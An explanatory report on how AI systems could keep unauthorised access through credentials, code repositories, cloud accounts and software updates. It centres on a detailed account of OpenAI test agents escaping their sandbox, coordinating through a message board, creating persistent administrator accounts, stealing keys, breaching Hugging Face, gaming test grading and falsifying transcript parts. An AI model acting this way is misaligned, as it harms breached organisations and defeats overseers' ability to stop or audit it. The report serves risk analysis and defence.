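# Loss of control through cyber channels: how an AI system could keep access through identities, code repositories, cloud accounts and software updates

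## What is loss of control through cyber channels?

Loss of control through cyber channels is the possibility that an AI system keeps access to accounts, code or computers that its operators never granted or can no longer withdraw, and continues to act there when nobody can stop it without great expense or disruption. It can start with a routine task. For example, a company asks an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools such as a command line or a browser to work through many steps on its own) to move files from one server to another. The agent creates an account on the second server to make the copying easier, and the account still works after the company shuts the agent down.

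Nothing has malfunctioned in this example. The agent was a program on one machine, and the account is an entry in another machine's list of users. Stopping the program doesn't delete the account unless somebody has built a link between the two. In a less innocent case, on July 5, 2026, incident responders at OpenAI found an unauthorised account on one of the company's internal software servers. OpenAI's own agents had created the account during a cybersecurity test, as the company explained in a technical report that August. The responders took the server offline the same day, but about a week later other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

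Security engineers call an account like that a foothold, which is anything that gives lasting access, such as an account, a key or a piece of altered code. A single forgotten foothold is a nuisance, but the worry is what a more capable system could do with many of them.

### Definitions and degrees

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". It reports that experts disagree deeply about how likely this is. Some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

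Loss-of-control scenarios can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the passive form, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Footholds belong mainly to the active form, but passive loss of control can make them easier to establish. If a company lets agents manage its user accounts for convenience, after a few years nobody there may know which accounts ought to exist. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes accidental loss of control, which calls for something like a circuit breaker, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against its operators and the response needs to be able to escalate.

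*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss-of-control events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date". Other definitions set the bar much lower. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which on a literal reading covers a coding agent that wipes a database after its user told it to change nothing. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and counts any unauthorised action that has an outside effect before something blocks it. That measure is useful for an experiment, but as a general definition it would make loss of control a daily event and leave no term for cases where people cannot get control back.

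To bring some order to this, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, placed scenarios on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence, in their sense, is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
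- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

They set the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level cyberattacks. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of those were Bounded and four were Strict. None fell below the line, so they concluded that incidents of the kind seen by late 2025 are Deviations rather than loss of control.

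Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes of their graph, so no scenario on it can be both low in damage and hard to stop. This is an important weakness for cyber channels, because an AI system that held working accounts in a dozen organisations, and did little with them, might be very hard to dislodge while having caused almost no damage so far. None of the three degrees fits this case well. The 2026 definition fits it better because it depends on the cost of regaining control and does not specify an amount of damage.

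### Access, persistence and loss of control

Unauthorised access means entering a system, or using part of it, without permission. In security, persistence means access that survives the end of a task, a restart or a password change. Either can occur without the other. An agent that finds a stranger's password online, uses it to read one file and never returns has unauthorised access without persistence. An agent copying files may have permission to create an account and still gain persistence that nobody approved, if the account remains after the job ends.

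The two together do not amount to loss of control unless the system is still running somewhere, it uses its access, and people cannot remove it without unacceptable disruption or expense. Stix and colleagues give one example of such disruption: stopping the system might mean shutting down or replacing critical servers. Suppose instead that an agent breaks into a server and leaves two extra accounts behind. If an administrator can find and delete both and replace the passwords in an afternoon, the company has had a security incident and has regained control with little effort. A foothold also has no effect until something uses it. The agent that made it may no longer be running, and a later agent would have to come across the login details or a note about them.

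It also depends on who "anyone" is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely define control before discussing its loss. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that people have it at different levels and relative to one another. For example, a company whose server an outside agent has entered may be unable to stop that agent, while the developer running the agent could switch it off within minutes if it knew about the intrusion. The company has lost control of its server, but loss of control in the sense of Bengio and colleagues would require that the developer could not stop the agent either.

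The word "persistence" can be confusing because OpenAI also uses it to describe how its models "worked persistently" and rarely gave up on a task. Perseverance is a clearer name for that trait. Perseverance can lead to lasting access, because a model that keeps trying may eventually create an account or copy a key to get around an obstacle. But it doesn't always, and a careless agent can leave a permanent account behind on its first attempt.

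### What software infrastructure takes on trust

Computers in a modern organisation check that a request comes with a credential, but seldom establish who is making it. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, a token or a key. A person types a password once and receives a token, a string of characters that gives access to whoever presents it and usually expires after a set time. With somebody else's token, an AI system could act under that person's name until the token expired or an administrator cancelled it. A signing key is more serious. It is the secret a system uses to mark its tokens as genuine, so whoever holds it can produce new tokens that the system accepts, and expiry no longer limits their access much.

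Programs need identities too. The software that backs up a database every night logs in through a service account, which has no individual user who might question a strange login or whose departure would prompt the company to close the account. An AI system could use such an account as a working identity that nobody regards as their own.

Programmers keep a program's source code in a repository, which records each change. In many companies, an approved change starts an automated build, in which other software fetches, tests and packages the code and often puts it into use without further human action. An AI system that can change the code could therefore act through later versions of the program on machines where it never had an account.

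Most programs also contain components written by strangers. Programmers' tools automatically download these components, and any others they depend on, from a package registry, which is a public or internal store of software. Finished programs similarly receive new versions through an update channel, which delivers software to machines that already trust its source. An AI system that controlled a popular package or an update channel could gain access to organisations that have never dealt with it. Engineers call this a supply-chain attack because the intruder compromises software that the victims install, rather than attacking each victim separately.

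Anyone with access to a cloud account can rent computers by the hour, and the provider bills the account's owner. Such an account could give an AI system somewhere to run. To run a copy of itself there, the system would also need its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hardware powerful enough to run them.

Defenders depend on logs, which record what each account did and when, to find any other misuse. An AI system that can read the logs could learn how much its operators know. If it can also change them, it could leave the operators with a false record of what happened.

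Organisations rely on this trust because no company could have a person approve every nightly backup or read every line of every component. Instead, people grant access once and machines accept it many thousands of times. A valid credential therefore proves only that somebody granted access at some point. It doesn't show whether the reason still holds or what is using the credential now.

### Misuse and unsanctioned action

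A criminal group that uses an AI model to search for passwords is misusing it, but the group still controls the model, so this is not loss of control as defined above. This report is about cases where an AI system goes beyond what anyone asked. OpenAI describes the events of July 2026 as such a case, saying its models' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

These cases overlap in one situation. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less of it. This misuse would become loss of control if the system also escaped that person's control. Otherwise, attacks led by people matter here only as evidence of how a channel works. A stolen key gives any holder the same access, so a theft by a person can show how far that access reaches and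 how long it lasts, but it is not evidence that an AI system would take the key unprompted.

An AI agent can take an unsanctioned action without an attacker or a hostile aim. Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested five models in 1,800 runs of simulated work across 16 domains, from sorting email to migrating a dataset. Long tasks produce more text than a model can work with at once, so the software running an agent periodically replaces the history with a summary. In some runs, the researchers supplied a summary that kept the goal and progress but omitted the prohibitions. When a forbidden action was available in these runs, the violation rate reached 55% in the main experiment and 62% in ten further domains, even though the models could always finish the job by permitted means. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored the prohibitions. These results suggest that a dangerous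 action doesn't require a dangerous goal, but they don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers removed the prohibitions deliberately in a simulation.

### Means, motive and opportunity

The evidence about AI systems and lasting access falls under three questions: could a system do it, would it try, and would anything stop it? Several groups use versions of these questions. Bengio and colleagues list sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which borrows from criminology, lists capability, misaligned motive and the evasion of monitoring.

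Means covers skills such as finding weaknesses in software, carrying out long plans and setting up working copies on new machines. Research on these skills goes out of date quickly. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on eight properties relevant to loss of control and judged the overall case "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of loss of control. Their two studies on autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself elsewhere, conflicted. Their evidence concerns systems available up to mid-2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

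"Motive" here means a tendency to act in a certain way when the chance arises, and doesn't imply that an AI system has feelings. The motives in the criminological framework are curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI and a craving for approval. The framework omits determination to finish the assigned task, which is odd because OpenAI gives roughly that explanation for its own agents' behaviour.

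Opportunity depends mostly on how people deploy and oversee the AI system. Bengio and colleagues break the deployment environment down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, however capable the chatbot is. Opportunity also depends on monitoring and on how quickly people respond.

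Keeping the questions apart helps avoid the common mistake of treating evidence on one as evidence on another. If researchers tell a model to break into a test network and it succeeds, they learn about its means but almost nothing about its motive. If an agent gets out of a badly configured test environment, somebody has to work out how much its tendencies and the environment's defences each contributed. The answers can also differ. In a study of agents inside four AI companies, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that the agents plausibly had the means and the motive to start a small rogue deployment (agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

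## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they could reach, and spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". The agents got out through OpenAI's internal store of software packages, which other agents had been misusing since the spring.

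### The test and the package store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must turn it into a working attack. As proof, the agent returns a "flag", a piece of text that it should be able to read only if the attack works. OpenAI runs the test to measure how well a model can hack before deciding on safeguards, so it had switched off the filters that block high-risk hacking in its products. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated".

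The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI made one exception to their isolation by letting agents use an internal package registry, because they often need to install software. The registry ran a copy of Artifactory, a commercial product that downloaded packages from public registries for the agents and kept them for reuse. The registry could therefore reach the internet, although the agents could not. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but large numbers of them used the same registry, many with the same credential, so an agent could leave something there that others could find.

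About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persevere and to work with other agents, and had never planned to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its hacking filters off. These percentages come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

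### Notes in the package store

On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried for a long time to reach the files through the package store. It failed, but happened to write a file to the store in the process. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

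By May 13, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own. The shared credential already let them write to the store, so they didn't have to break into anything. Over time the notes became what OpenAI calls a message board. On May 26, agents found a way to make the store fetch material from the internet for them, partly by using information that others had posted. An OpenAI team noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled the later outage did not know about the board.

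On June 26, some of the agents taking ExploitGym turned the ordinary shared credential into administrator access to the store. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts of their own. They then installed add-ons that let them run commands on the store's server. The accounts and add-ons would outlast the token that first gave the agents administrator access.

This lasted until late on July 4, when the agents' own traffic made the store unavailable. Responders found the intrusion and took the store offline. OpenAI then built a new one, blocked the route to administrator access and stopped giving new test runs the shared credential. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

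The new store kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. Just after midnight on July 8 (all times here are UTC), agents reached an outside website through it, and by that afternoon they were again leaving messages for one another, this time in the names of folders. New agents could recreate the board without having seen any of the old messages, because erasing those messages had not changed the model. OpenAI had trained the model partly during the weeks when the first board existed, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate.

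### The intrusion

The most important board began at about 23:00 on July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed others using the same store and posted a request for ideas. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours after that first post, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, and about 1,200 of them had used the board by July 13. Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files from these 1,200 agents and found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

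First, on the morning of July 9, the agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open for anyone to use without logging in. The application ran CyberGym, a test much like ExploitGym. The agents could run programs there with full internet access, whereas the package store let them send only limited requests. That evening they found a leaked credential for somebody's account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and began keeping files in the account.

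On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The credentials let agents upload material to the site as if they were ordinary users. The agents hoped to find test solutions there, though Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was marked.

Early the next morning, one agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers leak secrets when they processed it. At 04:38 on July 11, the agent obtained credentials for the company's production systems, the computers that run the live service. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

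At 16:07 that day, an agent ran its own command on one of the workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. Another agent then set up a way to control such workers remotely, and the agents eventually ran code on 41 of them. Before midnight, they had gained full control of one underlying machine and read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the company's clusters (groups of machines that run software together).

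By the early hours of July 12, the agents had administrative access across several clusters. OpenAI says they got there from a single worker in under 13 hours. In one cluster, this access let them see what an administrator sees but not change it, while in others they could start programs with broad privileges.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended them. An AI-assisted analysis had identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning. The number of messages on the board fell sharply.

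Some of the most serious steps came after the mass stop. More than 21 hours later, the remaining agents connected the Modal machine to Hugging Face's private network. Soon after midnight on July 13, they downloaded four private code repositories. They later proposed a change to the company's code, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face locked the agents out that day and asked Modal to shut them out of the hijacked application.

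Also on July 13, agents broke into OpenAI's own package store again and took the key it used to sign administrator tokens, which other agents used on July 19. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until July 20, after it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

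### How many actions, over how many days?

Accounts of the attack's size and length seem to disagree. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions both "tens of thousands of automated actions" and more than 17,000 recorded events, and says the attack spread through its clusters during a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated both numbers. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its figure of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, a span of roughly four and a half days. But another passage from the timeline, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, says the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure.

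The daily figures, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* took from Hugging Face's timeline, explain most of the difference:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---:|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
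| July 12 | 3,892 | Entering the internal network and reaching source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing access and cleaning up |

About 4,900 of the actions came on July 9 and 10, before any agent had extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, so at most about 12,700 can belong to the intrusion itself. The longer period includes this preparation, and the shorter one starts on July 11. About two thirds of the recorded actions took place over the weekend of July 11 and 12.

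The 17,600 figure also counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Its investigators reconstructed them from logs the agents left on the hijacked Modal machine, then compared them with Hugging Face's own records. "Tens of thousands" may be a loose estimate of the full total, but neither company has published an exact total. The 70,000 messages and files are a separate count, because the agents posted them inside OpenAI, where Hugging Face could not see them.

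### Several channels at once

Many of the agents' steps depended on access they had already gained elsewhere. The exposed user credentials let them upload a dataset to Hugging Face but not read the company's secrets, which they obtained through the dataset. They then used those secrets on the Modal machine, because OpenAI's network blocked some direct connections to Hugging Face and the package store was too limited for many requests.

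Hugging Face's private network admitted only enrolled machines, to keep outsiders away from the company's source code. The agents found an enrolment key among the company's secrets and used it to enrol the Modal machine they controlled, which an unrelated Modal customer was renting. This got them past the network protections around the code repositories.

The agents also obtained a 731-megabyte private file from CyberGym. An agent working on the Modal machine created its own access token with signing material stolen from Hugging Face, and used the token to download the file from a user's account. That evening, an agent brought the file into OpenAI's test environment through the package store. The download relied on infrastructure belonging to OpenAI, Hugging Face and a Modal customer, none of whom had agreed to it.

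From July 9 to 13, the agents used the storage account at Organization 1 to hold responses from other services, more credentials and files for later attacks. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI said that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. One was a relay and staging point, and another stored data. The agents only read from the other two and did not use them against Hugging Face. They also passed material through public web tools, such as text-sharing sites, without breaking into them.

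Most of these channels took little or no hacking skill to enter. The user credentials and the storage account's credential were already exposed, and the Modal application required no login. But the agents needed skill to break out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face's production systems, where they found and used weaknesses unknown to the software's makers. Better password protection would have slowed the agents, but they had other ways to look for access.

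### How one agent's access outlived its run

An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, uses up its budget or is stopped. Normally, other agents can't then use what it learned. The message board was separate from any individual run, so a password or working method posted there remained after the run of the agent that found it had ended. A later agent could read the post and use the access without repeating the work.

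One agent obtained a Hugging Face production credential on July 11 and shared it on the board. An agent in a separate test run used it to recover credentials for cloud storage, checked that they were valid and reported this on the board. A third agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Many agents, including those running on another model, could therefore use a credential that one agent had stolen.

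Agents also used the board to pass on unfinished work. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 had started it, a new agent with the same task said that it had a much larger budget left. PHASEONE10841 sent it a compressed file of findings, and the successor began assigning work to others. While active, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to this successor, sometimes through other agents. Most of that work was research into cheating on the test, though a little concerned Hugging Face.

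Agents sometimes helped each other even when this could not help with their own tasks. A few that were about to finish left small programs running to report how the marking process worked. One of these programs posted part of the answer on the board after its agent had submitted. This gave the agents that read the message evidence they could not have gathered during their own runs.

As traffic grew, the agents developed rules. They made folders to use as personal mailboxes, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared equipment. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check that they came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys for this, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

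But the coordination was uneven. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent complained that another's programs were blocking its queue on Hugging Face's workers and that nobody had answered its requests to pause. The agents did not act as a single system with one plan, though they sometimes called themselves a "swarm".

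It is also hard to tell how much the board contributed to their success. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They point to experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. But they didn't test single agents for comparison, and they note that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The group did not find a general way to defeat the marking system before July 13.

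The thefts continued without the main coordinators after the mass stop on July 12, which suggests that the remaining agents relied on the board. But some of them may already have had the credentials in their own notes and so not have needed it.

Information about access could remain on the board after the credentials themselves stopped working. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials, agents that tried them got errors, and one posted that a token had stopped working. New agents learned from the board where to find footholds that still worked.

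### What the agents did not affect

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and had read some operational records of searches on its dataset server. It found no other effect on customers' models, datasets or hosted applications. The company checked its published packages and the software images it uses to run its service, and found no tampering.

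OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Modal said that its platform and the isolation between its customers had not been breached, since the agents controlled only one customer's application. At Organization 1, OpenAI found no sign of damage beyond the use of one person's account. It also found no evidence that any machine had run a software image that its agents had substituted in the package store.

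The damage was modest given how much access the agents had. By July 12, they held credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging, code and several cloud services. One agent noted that a key it held could restart or delete running machines. It left the machines alone because of the ethical risk, but kept using other stolen credentials. Hugging Face's response ended the intrusion, but the agents' aims seem to have limited the damage as much as any technical barrier did.

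### What outsiders could check

Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure is particularly useful evidence because the company wrote it before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. It described a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and movement through several clusters. OpenAI's late-August report agrees on these points and adds what happened inside OpenAI. The figures of 41 workers, four repositories and 13 hours come from OpenAI, which was reporting on its own failure, although it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

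Wijk and colleagues instead set out to understand how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including ones about the agents' instructions, how they collaborated and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI set the study period as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the material came from July 7 or later.

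The investigation therefore did not cover the first message boards in May or the further compromise of OpenAI's systems up to July 19. It also did not cover how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators relied on the two companies' timelines for the technical details of the break-in at Hugging Face. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check its claims.

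OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote no more than thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, and it removed some details about training and budgets. The investigators state that, except where noted, these redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

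They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to its weights. They could study what the agents had done, but could not change the task or the instructions to see whether the agents would behave the same way again. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the behavior came from the model's tendencies and how much from a test full of very hard or impossible tasks.

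OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read in the time available, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face also used an AI model to reconstruct its timeline, but it chose one from another developer and ran it on its own machines.

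To check how complete their material was, Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages from the board and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. Some messages went through other channels, and agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The totals of 1,200 participants and 700 attackers are therefore estimates, but the missing material is unlikely to change the scale of the incident much.

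## How do accounts, tokens and keys give lasting access?

A valid credential is often more useful to an intruder than a software flaw. When a program's maker learns of a flaw, it can release a fix that protects every customer who installs it. A stolen password or token still works on fully updated software, because the software is designed to accept valid credentials. The intruder's login also looks normal, because it succeeds and the log records a real user's name, so the security team needs some other reason to become suspicious.

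Most credentials are short pieces of text that work from anywhere and keep working long after the session in which somebody found them. An AI agent can copy one into its notes, and another agent on a different machine can use it after the first has stopped. OpenAI's agents shared Hugging Face credentials this way.

A credential allows only what its owner could do, and the owner can cancel it. But someone first has to know that it exists and has leaked, and then replace it without breaking anything that depends on it.

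### Four kinds of credential

A leaked user access token opens one person's account in one service, and it may expire within an hour. But many services also issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires, so that the user doesn't have to keep logging in. Anyone who steals the refresh token can stay logged in for much longer. People forget these tokens because programs request and store them in the background. Changing the password doesn't always cancel them.

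A service account gives its holder a program's permissions, which may reach several systems at any hour. Its password or key may have no expiry date. To end the access, somebody has to replace the secret in every program that uses it, and missing one could stop the nightly backup. The engineer who set up the account may have left years ago. Such accounts are also very common. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) gives the ratio of machine identities to human ones as more than 80 to 1 in one passage and as high as 144 to 1 in another. These figures come from other sources, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but even a much lower one would mean that most of a company's identities don't belong to a person.

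An intruder who uses a stolen credential to create a new account no longer needs that credential. Even if the victim changes every known password, the new account will work until somebody finds and removes it. Responders can easily miss it because they start with the credential they know about, and an extra account looks much like a new contractor's. The two administrator accounts that agents created in OpenAI's package store gave them this kind of independent access. An AI system could also open accounts on public websites under an invented name, without breaking into anything.

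A signing key lets its holder produce tokens for any user the key covers, often including administrators. The access ends only when every system that trusts the key stops accepting it. Organisations tend not to replace signing keys, because the keys keep working without attention and a mistake during replacement can lock everybody out.

This order of seriousness is rough, because a service account that can administer a whole company's systems is more dangerous than the signing key of a small application.

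### How many secrets leak, and how long they work

The best public figures on leaked credentials come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools for finding "secrets", meaning passwords, keys and similar credentials left in code or messages. It scans the changes that programmers publish on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets there, 34% more than in 2024. The number of published changes grew faster, by about 43%, so the average change contained slightly fewer secrets. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during 2025, which may account for some of the increase in secrets found.

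How long these credentials keep working matters more for lasting access. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. A year earlier, the figure was nearly 70%. A heading in the company's report wrongly applies the 64% figure to all secrets leaked in 2022, but GitGuardian could not test many of the secrets it found. Some of the credentials that still work may not give access to anything important.

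GitGuardian found that 77% of the credentials leaked in 2025 still worked. Owners had therefore cancelled 23% of them, and only 36% of a group leaked three years earlier. These are different sets of credentials, but the comparison suggests that most cancellation happens early, and that a credential that still works after a year will probably work for several more.

GitGuardian attributes this mainly to the difficulty of replacing a credential that people have copied into build systems, several repositories and other companies' tools. It saw such copying directly in data from a supply-chain attack known as Shai-Hulud 2, in which the attackers' software collected secrets from 6,943 machines, most of them automated build machines. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the data, at least 3,760 of them still valid. On average, each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same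 machine. Deleting one copy would not stop an intruder from using the credential while it remained valid.

An AI agent inside a company may not need public leaks to find credentials. About 32% of the internal repositories that GitGuardian monitored contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded, 28% came entirely from sources other than code, such as workplace chat and support tickets. Companies often let agents read this material for their work.

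AI coding tools also add to the number of exposed credentials. In 2025, 3.2% of the public code changes that listed Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as a co-author exposed a credential, about twice the average for all public changes. The gap had closed by December, perhaps because the models improved.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a chat product for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their own customers' records. Each connection used an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another without the user's password. Drift therefore held working credentials for hundreds of companies.

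From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's security page. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used these tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

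The attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's platform, so no software update from Salesforce could have stopped the theft. The tokens contained no restriction to Drift's published list of addresses, so they also worked from machines that had nothing to do with Drift. Salesloft later told its partners that any successful connection from an address outside that list was suspect.

The intruder then searched the exported records for more credentials, including cloud keys and passwords. Larsen and colleagues think this was the main purpose of the theft. Cancelling the original tokens could not fully repair the damage, because each victim also had to search its own records for credentials the intruder might have found there.

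Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens for the Salesforce connection on August 20, but the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection. Google confirmed this theft on August 28, along with the intruder's use of those tokens on August 9 to read a very small number of email accounts. Clari/Salesloft eventually replaced the central keys behind all of Drift's OAuth connections, which cancelled every affected token at once. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with ordinary keys they managed themselves, and Salesloft could only advise them to cancel these one by one. Drift went offline on September 5 and returned on September 16.

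This attack shows that tokens stored at one company can give access to hundreds of other companies' systems, and that the tokens can be cancelled quickly only where someone controls them centrally. People carried it out, so it doesn't show that an AI system would attempt anything similar.

### What a short lifetime limits

Suppose an agent copies a credential without permission and defenders discover this after nine days. If they cancel the credential immediately, the agent will have had access for nine days or until the credential expired, whichever was shorter.

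| What the agent copied | Longest access before discovery | What ends the access |
|---|---:|---|
| A token that lasts one hour | 1 hour | The token expires |
| A token that lasts one year | 216 hours | Defenders cancel the token |
| A key that signs one-hour tokens | 216 hours | Defenders retire the key |

If nobody notices the theft, the one-hour token's expiry still protects the organisation, but the one-year token could keep working for most of the year, up to 8,760 hours.

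An agent can still do harm in an hour. OpenAI's agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board within 26 minutes of obtaining them. An agent could also use the hour to create a new account, which would not expire with the token. And if the agent still controls the machine that receives fresh tokens, it can take the next one.

Short token lifetimes give no protection if the agent has the signing key. It can make a new one-hour token every hour, or 216 in nine days, and so keep its access even though each token expires on time. Cancelling individual tokens doesn't help either, because the agent can make more.

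Replacing the key on a schedule would help only if a replacement fell between the theft and its discovery. If the key is replaced every 30 days and stolen at a random point in the cycle, the chance of a replacement within nine days of the theft is 30%. The main benefit of regular replacement is that it limits how long a stolen key works if nobody discovers the theft.

### Microsoft's 2016 signing key

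In spring 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government used one of Microsoft's signing keys to read email belonging to 22 organisations and over 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, wrote after interviewing Microsoft, its competitors and the victims.

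Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. It also had no system to warn staff that an active key was getting old. The seven-year-old key could therefore still sign tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted.

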